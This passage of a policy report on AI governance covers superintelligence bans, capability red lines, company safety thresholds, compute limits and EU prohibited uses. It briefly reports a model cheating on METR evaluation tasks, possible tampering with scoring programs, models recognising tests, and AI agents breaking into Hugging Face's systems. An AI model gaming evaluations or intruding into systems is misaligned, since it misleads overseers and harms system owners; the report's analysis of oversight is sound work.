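A national ban would not bind developers elsewhere. The British draft covers work only if a substantial part of it takes place in the United Kingdom, so a company could move the work abroad. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, accepts that a national law would not solve this problem and says that only agreements between countries can. Both bills would oblige their governments to seek such an agreement. The British draft would require at least two ministerial meetings a year on the subject, and the American bill would add export controls.

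Neither government wants a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government had also turned down a proposal for an emergency "kill switch". In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

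Burnham has since moved closer to ControlAI's view of the danger, but not to its remedy. On 30 November he told MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, which he called a dangerous tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails he wants other countries to accept. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check them, and AI should serve the public good. He hopes the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" along these lines in November 2027. None of the four guardrails forbids the automated AI research he warned about.

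President Trump openly opposes a ban. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations in September. The ban's sponsors are a Democrat and an independent, while a narrower American bill, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, has sponsors from both parties.

China's position is less clear. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" when Amodei called for a slower pace, and that President Xi Jinping believes AI will always remain under human control. Neither rules out a treaty. Supporters of a ban argue that an uncontrollable system would endanger its maker as much as anyone, so a government that understood this would have little reason to cheat. That argument applies only to governments that doubt they could control the system,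 since one that shared Xi's confidence might expect to gain a decisive advantage by building it.

Negotiators would also have to agree on what they were banning, and Trump has made that harder. He told the United Nations that American documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. In official American usage, a ban on superintelligence could therefore mean a ban on all AI.

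## Red lines for AI capabilities

A red line is something an AI system must not do, or must not be able to do, whatever its size or purpose. Red lines can apply to systems far short of superintelligence. The precursor skills in the British bill are one example, and scientists, campaigners and AI companies have proposed others.

### Can and does

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Three concern capabilities. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack by itself, or keep misleading its designers and regulators about the other dangers. A fourth restricts a system's actions, since it should not "take actions" to unduly increase its power. The last covers help with weapons of mass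 destruction. The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement".

Red lines can be set on a model's ability or on its conduct. A model that could break into a bank's computers but always refused to would cross only a line on ability, while a less capable model that tried and failed would cross only a line on conduct.

A developer can test for an ability before releasing a model, while bad conduct may be discovered only after it has done harm. But a red line on ability also stops models that would never have hurt anyone and, like the British precursor rules, can deprive society of useful skills, such as finding security flaws so they can be repaired. A red line on conduct would leave those skills available, but it depends on the model's refusals, and someone who steals a model can retrain it to stop refusing.

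The World Economic Forum (2025) gives breaking into computer systems as an example of behaviour to forbid. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Whether they also showed the ability that the Beijing scientists wanted to rule out depends on whether the damage was "serious". Words like "serious", "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot of room for judgement, so most of these lines are closer to Schelling's "some gas" than to his "no gas".

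### A deadline at the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including two former presidents, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, "by the end of 2026". The text left the choice of lines to governments, though its organisers offered examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that people cannot shut down. Leaving the choice open made the call easier to sign but postponed the hardest part of the negotiation.

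By early December 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement. The closest they came was probably a declaration that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted in September. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), the countries asked for compulsory testing before companies deploy advanced systems, independent evaluation, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

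President Trump told the UN that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. But he and President Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements restrain neither country and include no verification.

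At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Times of Israel, 2026). President Macron told the same summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security (*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, dpa-AFX). *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a proposal from campaigners for middle-sized powers to establish red lines around a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

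The great powers' reluctance is only part of the explanation. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* explains that governments disagree about what makes AI dangerous, particularly between richer and poorer countries. Even sympathetic experts struggle to agree on a list. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists candidate red lines on subjects from children's safety to critical infrastructure, but notes that participants did not fully agree on them. Talks on a narrower subject might not have moved faster. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for well over a decade, and in November they gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

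### From a threat to a safeguard

The leading AI companies had meanwhile set their own red lines. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the approach, in which a developer specifies risk thresholds in advance, commits to safeguards at each one, and is prepared to pause if the safeguards are not ready.

The developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause a disaster and what stops them now. Suppose the worry is someone with a science degree who wants to spread a known disease but lacks the practical knowledge to make it. The threshold is then a model's ability to supply that knowledge. The developer tests whether the model has this ability, and if so adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better security against theft of the model.

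OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open new ones. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery of useful security flaws |
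| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help to make new weapons that could do far more damage |

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High capability level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, because someone could steal such a model before its release.

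Anthropic's 2025 test of Claude Opus 4 is an example of the evidence used to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Volunteers had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who could also use the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent. The groups were small, and a good plan does not show that someone could build a working weapon. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold as its policy then defined it, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

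In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. It still judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Both can be true, because a model may help significantly with known weapons without helping with new ones, but outsiders have to rely heavily on Anthropic's judgement of where one kind of help ends and the other begins.

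### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, also as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it declared Astra its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model two days later.

The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company argues that the Critical level calls for stronger safeguards and that it had put them in place. This fits its 2025 framework, which called for development to stop at the Critical level only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

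So OpenAI's Critical threshold triggers duties. The Beijing scientists wanted a much stricter rule, that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. A model that meets OpenAI's definition of Critical could almost certainly carry out such attacks. OpenAI kept Astra's ability and restricted who could use it.

OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing an inconvenient finding about its own product. The threshold was also binding, since it interrupted work and kept functions from paying customers. But OpenAI had written the definition, run the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough, all within 27 days of its first warning. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from November 2026, objects that companies across the industry decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

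### A pledge withdrawn

Anthropic had promised to pause development if a model reached a threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. Such promises were once a normal part of AI developers' safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one without the pledge. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

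Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to publishing safety improvement plans and regular risk reports.

Critics replied that a pause was the most important part of the policy. Chris Painter of METR echoed Schelling's worry about small retreats, telling *Time* magazine that without a clear tripwire, danger might grow slowly with no single moment that set off an alarm.

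Anthropic's argument is serious, because a company that pauses alone loses a great deal and may delay the danger very little. However, every developer with a close rival can make the same argument, so it counts against almost any promise a company makes alone. The escape clauses in the 1936 naval treaty at least required a rival to exceed the limits or refuse to join, whereas Anthropic can be released from its commitment when a rival has only kept up.

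Still, the old pledge seems never to have forced a long halt, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it. By withdrawing it openly, the company at least avoided letting everyone rely on the promise until it failed.

### Proving that a model cannot

A tester can show that a model has a dangerous ability with one convincing demonstration, but showing that it lacks the ability requires ruling out every way of drawing it out, including better instructions, extra tools, further training and more attempts.

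The number of attempts alone can greatly change what a test finds. Suppose a model breaks into a computer system 2 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries ten times has an 18 per cent chance of seeing a success. An attacker who tries a hundred times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one, which may be all the attacker needs. A statement that a model "cannot" do something therefore means that it did not do it with the amount of effort the testers made. METR accordingly lists full elicitation, a real attempt to bring out everything a model can do, among the common elements of company policies.

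Tests also become too easy. If every dangerous model would pass a test, a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may be anywhere from slightly to extremely dangerous. Once every new model passes, the test no longer distinguishes them. Developers can then write a harder test, which takes time, or assume the worst, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done when they said they could not rule out a dangerous capability.

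Even a good test needs scoring rules, as METR found in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on some tasks, and its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of the same length. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30.

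| Treatment of cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40 per cent |
| Leave those attempts out | 57 per cent |
| Count it as success | 70 per cent |

If the red line is at 50 per cent, the first method puts the model below it and the other two put it above. None of the methods is obviously right. A model that tampers with the scoring program has not done the task, but it has shown a skill that a cyber threshold should cover.

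METR did not regard its figures for Sol as robust, and had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The largest figure is more than 20 times the smallest, a far wider spread than in the dispute over Soviet test yields. There is no equivalent of a calibration explosion to settle which figure is correct. Yoshua Bengio warned in July 2026 that models may also recognise when they are being tested, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

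### Letting outsiders check

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that outsiders have few reliable ways to check developers' safety claims. They propose audits based on deep access to confidential information, at four levels of rigour. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to withstand deception.

Under the American framework of November 2026, government agencies would set hazard levels for AI within six months and require safeguards at each level, much as officials do for nuclear facilities and laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do. California's governor has recommended a similar plan. As Wiblin describes it in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the plan would put every major AI company under continuous independent evaluation and let the state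 order a model shut down in an emergency. It was not yet law in early December.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how advanced AI is developed and deployed in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Focusing on process makes sense because an auditor can establish that a company ran the agreed tests, made a proper effort, tested the same model it later released, and waited for the results before releasing it. An auditor can also stop the company from choosing a flattering scoring rule afterwards.

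But a company could follow every step and still release a model that crossed a red line, if the tests missed the relevant ability. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt, concludes in its *Summary* (2026) that AI abilities are still outpacing evaluators' capacity to test them. An audit can therefore make a developer's claims more honest without making the tests behind them much better. Audits would still be useful, because much of the present distrust concerns what companies choose to test and disclose.

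Without agreed thresholds, outside checking can also become arbitrary, because a government can punish a company that kept its commitments or excuse one that broke them. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticizes the industry's recent commitments for including no thresholds that show when a company has broken them.

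Finding the auditors may be difficult too. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies can earn $500,000 to $3 million (Uppsala University, 2026). Chemical weapons inspectors look for substances such as sarin, which has no civilian use, whereas AI auditors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous and revise that judgement every 6 to 24 months as models improved.

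The main obstacle between rival countries is access for inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies now, without waiting for new monitoring technology. This would probably work technically, but each government would have to open its most valuable laboratories to people its rival trusted. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in 1963 the superpowers could not agree on whether a full nuclear test ban should allow three inspections a year or seven, even though the inspectors would have visited patches of ground, which are less sensitive than AI laboratories.

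A country could also submit a weaker model for testing than the one it used. MIRI expects basic techniques for catching such a switch to be available soon, but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced government. The UN's scientific advisers focus on computing power, which is easier to check. Their *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure it and that only a few companies have enough to build the most advanced systems.

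## Limits on training compute

Developers must plan and pay for a model's computation before they can test what the model can do. Several laws therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for how capable it will be.

### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that people often confuse FLOP, a count of operations, with FLOPS, a speed in operations per second, even in official documents. The main threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

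Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe two ways to estimate the total. The first uses the model's design. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations for each active parameter, parameters being the adjustable numbers that store what the model has learned. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so

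training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 6 gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula is only about 6 per cent too low.

The second method uses the hardware:

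training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed achieved

Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Training usually achieves 20 to 60 per cent of this speed. At 40 per cent, the chips would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is plausible because most leading training runs last two to four months. An auditor who knew the real duration and efficiency could check one estimate against the other.

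Even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. American officials claimed the same accuracy for their estimates of Soviet test yields. An error of that size would not matter for Llama 3.1, whose training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold, but a model that outsiders estimate at 8 × 10^24 operations could be above or below it.

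### Duties and caps

A compute threshold triggers legal duties above a given amount of training compute, while a compute cap forbids training above it. Current laws contain only thresholds.

| Rule | Training compute | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 | Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports |
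| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Transparency duties, incident reports |
| MIRI draft treaty, fine-tuning | 10^23 | Prohibition |
| MIRI draft treaty, pre-training | 10^24 | Prohibition |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The model's provider can contest this but, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), bears the burden of proof. The European Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in the same class if it is equally capable. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce providers' duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

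The most detailed proposal for a cap is a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in 2025. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises its limits. The treaty would ban pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, above 10^24 FLOP, and fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would stay legal, but inspectors would monitor it.

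These limits would constrain developers immediately. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, used about 38 times the permitted pre-training compute, and DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times as much as permitted. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. The American superintelligence bill, with its pause above 10^25 FLOP, falls between the EU law and the treaty.

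The treaty's hardware rules are meant to stop anyone from exceeding the cap in secret. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be registered and monitored. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the rest of the system. Governments would move larger clusters into monitored data centres, track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres, and let other countries verify all this. The threshold of 16 is low enough that a single unregistered cluster could not break the cap quickly. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

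However, Rahman finds that developers could now spread a large training run across many small sites, which makes the treaty's rules easier to evade than its drafters intended. He recommends tighter registration rules, chip tracking and whistleblower protection.

### Why regulators count computation

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect it because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can deny people access to the chips, and the amount of computing power is quantifiable.

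A developer also knows early how much compute it will use, because training requires "upfront allocation of compute resources", as the AI Act puts it in a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons. The Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer would usually be sure of this one to three weeks before the main training begins. A regulator could then step in before a dangerous model existed.

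Few organisations can afford to train the largest models, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. Training is also easier to monitor than the use of a finished model. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once somebody has released a dangerous model, a government would have to monitor far more computers to control its use.

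Training compute is loosely correlated with capability. Among 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next piece of text. Compute also helps to predict a model's average score over many tasks, but Erben and colleagues caution that it does not reliably predict performance on any one task. Training compute is therefore poor evidence of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but it is more useful for deciding which models regulators should examine first.

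### How a fixed number drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. Then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

A threshold has to fall by the same factor each year to go on covering that capability. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement falls as follows:

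| g | After one year | After three years | Time to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Nobody knows g precisely. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a range of 2 to 6, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators review the threshold twice a year. To keep covering the same capability, regulators would have to cut the threshold by 42 per cent at each review if g were 3, and by 59 per cent if g were 6.

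Falling compute requirements matter most for a cap. The MIRI draft sets its cap at 10^24 FLOP, far below the compute of today's leading models, but this margin of safety shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If a catastrophically dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train today, and that requirement falls by a factor of g each year, such a model would come within the cap after 6.3 years at g = 3, 3.9 years at g = 6 and 1.7 years at g = 60.

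The cap might change g. The published estimates come from years when developers could train the largest models they could afford. Under a cap, researchers could not test ideas on very large models, which might slow their progress. But greater efficiency would be the main legal route to a more capable model, so they would have more reason to look for it, much as the designers of treaty cruisers looked for ways to save weight.

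The treaty's drafters would therefore also restrict research, including work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps developers spread training across sites. Barnett expects governments would need some such restriction to hold back AI for more than a few months. He suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which may be practical while few people can advance the field. But the treaty would then be much more than a simple numerical limit. To keep that limit useful, governments would have to close part of a scientific field and decide where its boundary lies, which is usually difficult.

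A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because compute budgets are growing. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models grows by a factor of four to five a year. At a factor of 4.5, a developer whose largest run uses 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 about 18 months later. If the largest model in 2023 used twice the EU threshold, then after three years of such growth, even a model with one-hundredth of the leading model's compute at that point would exceed the threshold.

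The training compute of individual products can grow much more slowly than this. Rahman reproduces estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that GPT-5, which OpenAI released nearly two and a half years later, took 6.6 × 10^25, only about three times as much. Still, models that were once exceptional become common as more developers can afford to train them.

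A regulator who wants to cover every model above a certain level of capability has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, while one who wants to examine only the most advanced models, perhaps because the office can test only a few, has to raise it as budgets grow. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim. They would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising it to 10^26. They also argue that society may adapt to a capability that was once dangerous, for example by using other AI models for defence.

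### Europe's number stays put

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technological change makes this necessary, which it can do without a new law. Most of the recorded pressure has been to raise it. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarises a July 2025 statement in which experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models also urged an increase.

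Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, cited an internal document showing that in February 2026 the Commission gave low priority to the separate criteria for designating models as a systemic risk. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) suggests that a review of the compute threshold was among the year's priorities. But in April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass it within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). EU lawmakers amended other parts of the AI Act that summer. The official text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

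The EU's threshold has stayed the same, but the capability it corresponds to has already risen. If g has been 3 since the EU settled on the threshold in 2023, 10^25 FLOP now produces about as much capability as 2.7 × 10^26 did then. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt models that would have taken up to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP to train in 2023, well above what any developer was using at the time. The increase might still be sensible if the Commission's staff can examine only 20 models properly. But it would repeat what happened with the American supercomputer limits, which officials kept raising to match the market.

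### What the count leaves out

Training compute does not include inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. Developers can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times and choose the best answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. He offers this as a possibility, not a measurement. He also notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one covers inference.

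A limit on training compute would miss the extra inference that improves a single answer, which may take very little compute by comparison. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 8 × 10^15 operations for an answer of 10,000 tokens. A user who asked for a thousand such answers and kept the best would use about 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the training compute. Total inference across all users is far larger, since a popular service can quickly produce the roughly 4.7 billion answers that would equal the training compute.

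Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes training compute harder to count. Erben and colleagues would count the computation the larger model uses while helping to train the smaller one, but not the computation used to train the larger model. The smaller model can then gain abilities that took a lot of computation to develop, while its own total stays low. They are less sure about text that a model generates and developers reuse in several training runs. Their principle would exclude the computation used to generate that text, but the preamble to the AI Act lists generating such data among the activities that improve a model's capabilities.

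Developers can also build on existing models. If someone combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, the total could reasonably be counted as 10^26, but Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest of the ten. They accept that a developer could use this rule to hide computation, and would change it if that became common. Pinsent Masons reports that the EU's AI Office has proposed that a company modifying somebody else's model should take on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The office knew of no modification that large. The MIRI draft is much stricter, with a fine-tuning limit about 33 times lower.

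The computer scientist Sara Hooker concludes from problems like these that compute thresholds are shortsighted. In Ansari's summary, she argues that they leave out improvements made after training and depend on a stable relationship between compute and risk that the evidence does not support. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos describe four ways to get around a threshold: fine-tuning, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute at inference. But they treat these as loopholes for lawmakers to close, not as reasons to give up the threshold.

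Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds on narrower grounds. They see compute as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, after which tests of those models determine what precautions are necessary. Hooker's criticism is much weaker against this use. The provider of a harmless model caught by the filter does some unnecessary work but can contest the classification, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that the filter misses.

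A cap can't be defended as a trigger for closer examination, because it replaces that examination. A developer can't show that a prohibited model would have been harmless, since nobody can legally train it and test it. A dangerous model below the cap would be legal unless another rule covered it. Supporters of the treaty can answer that its monitoring begins at 10^22 operations, a hundredth of the cap, and that wrongly stopping some harmless projects is acceptable if a single mistake could be catastrophic. Counting operations more accurately would not settle this dispute.

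### Checking the count

The EU and the United States have relied on developers to report their own training compute. In his paper on hardware, Ansari finds that no government has an independent technical means of confirming these figures or detecting undisclosed training runs.

Some checks are available now. Erben and colleagues would require companies to report both the design-based and the hardware-based estimate, and would investigate models that performed unusually well for their declared compute. Cloud companies already keep billing records of who used which chips and for how long. In tests with cooperative users, software has identified AI training from electricity use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 per cent accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested such software against a developer trying to disguise the work, and electricity use alone isn't enough to tell AI training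 from a climate simulation.

A treaty between rivals would need better evidence. Counters built into the chips could record operations directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Inspectors would also need a way to rule out secret clusters at military sites, where governments are least willing to admit them. Until then, each side might have only a rough idea of how much computing the other was doing, even if the treaty set an exact limit.

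### Limiting data centres

Another approach is to limit the physical equipment instead of the operations it performs. Senator Sanders's moratorium bill, published on his U.S. Senate website, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use liquid cooling.

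A building is much harder to hide than a calculation, and an official can check its power supply without learning anything about a company's algorithms. The moratorium would also restrain inference, which uses the same buildings. But the 20-megawatt limit is a crude proxy. If each H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 20 megawatts could run about 14,000 of them. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, in about 20 days. A site just under the limit could therefore train a model above that threshold, so whether the moratorium covered such training would depend largely on the undefined words "at scale". The moratorium could also cover a weather service's liquid-cooled supercomputer if it drew enough power.

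The moratorium would resemble the battleship holiday of 1922, since companies could keep using what they had already built. Their hardware would also become more productive as algorithms improved. If g were 3, a data centre with no new chips could train in four months a model that would have taken it a year with the previous year's algorithms.

Sanders's bill would lift the moratorium only after Congress had passed laws that met several conditions. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before their release, ensure that workers share in the gains, and let communities reject new data centres. They would also have to ensure that new centres provide union jobs and do not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. The bill would also forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. These aims could bring together people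 who worry about catastrophe, unemployment and electricity prices, but they make the moratorium harder to lift. A company could prove that its models were safe and still be unable to build a data centre because it would raise local electricity bills.

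## Prohibited uses of AI

Limits on training compute apply to the people who build AI models, while use-based restraint forbids some uses of the models. British law similarly lets a researcher edit an embryo but not place it in a womb. The European Union has gone furthest with use-based restraint. Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited eight practices since 2 February 2025, and lawmakers have added two more prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026.

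*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of legal commentaries by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the Act bans certain uses of AI but does not ban any technology outright. For example, an employer may not use a camera to read its workers' emotions, but a shop may use the same camera to read its customers' emotions.

### Eight practices and their conditions

Each prohibition applies only if all its conditions hold. This table condenses the original eight from the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

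| Practice | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | It distorts their decisions and is at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | The same |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or personality | The score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
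| Building face-recognition databases | The images come from untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV |
| Inferring emotions | It happens at work or in education, and not for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | It sorts people individually; some police work is exempt |
| Identifying people live in public places, for example by their faces | It is for law enforcement and outside three permitted purposes |

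The first two bans cover systems whose objective *or effect* is to distort behaviour, so a company can't defend a harmful product by claiming good intentions. But the harm has to be significant, so an advertisement that tricks people into buying overpriced shampoo probably isn't covered.

The word "solely" leaves room for exceptions to the ban on crime prediction, much as "sole object" in the 1899 declaration on gas shells left room for a second purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial may consult a tool trained on people's income and employment as well as their criminal histories, because the tool only supports a human assessment of verifiable facts. Police may also score neighbourhoods for burglary risk. But if they add a neighbourhood's score to a resident's profile,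 the Commission treats the system as profiling a person, and the ban may apply.

The rules on live identification are the most detailed. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find someone suspected of a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow the use, and police may use it only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if their application is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything.

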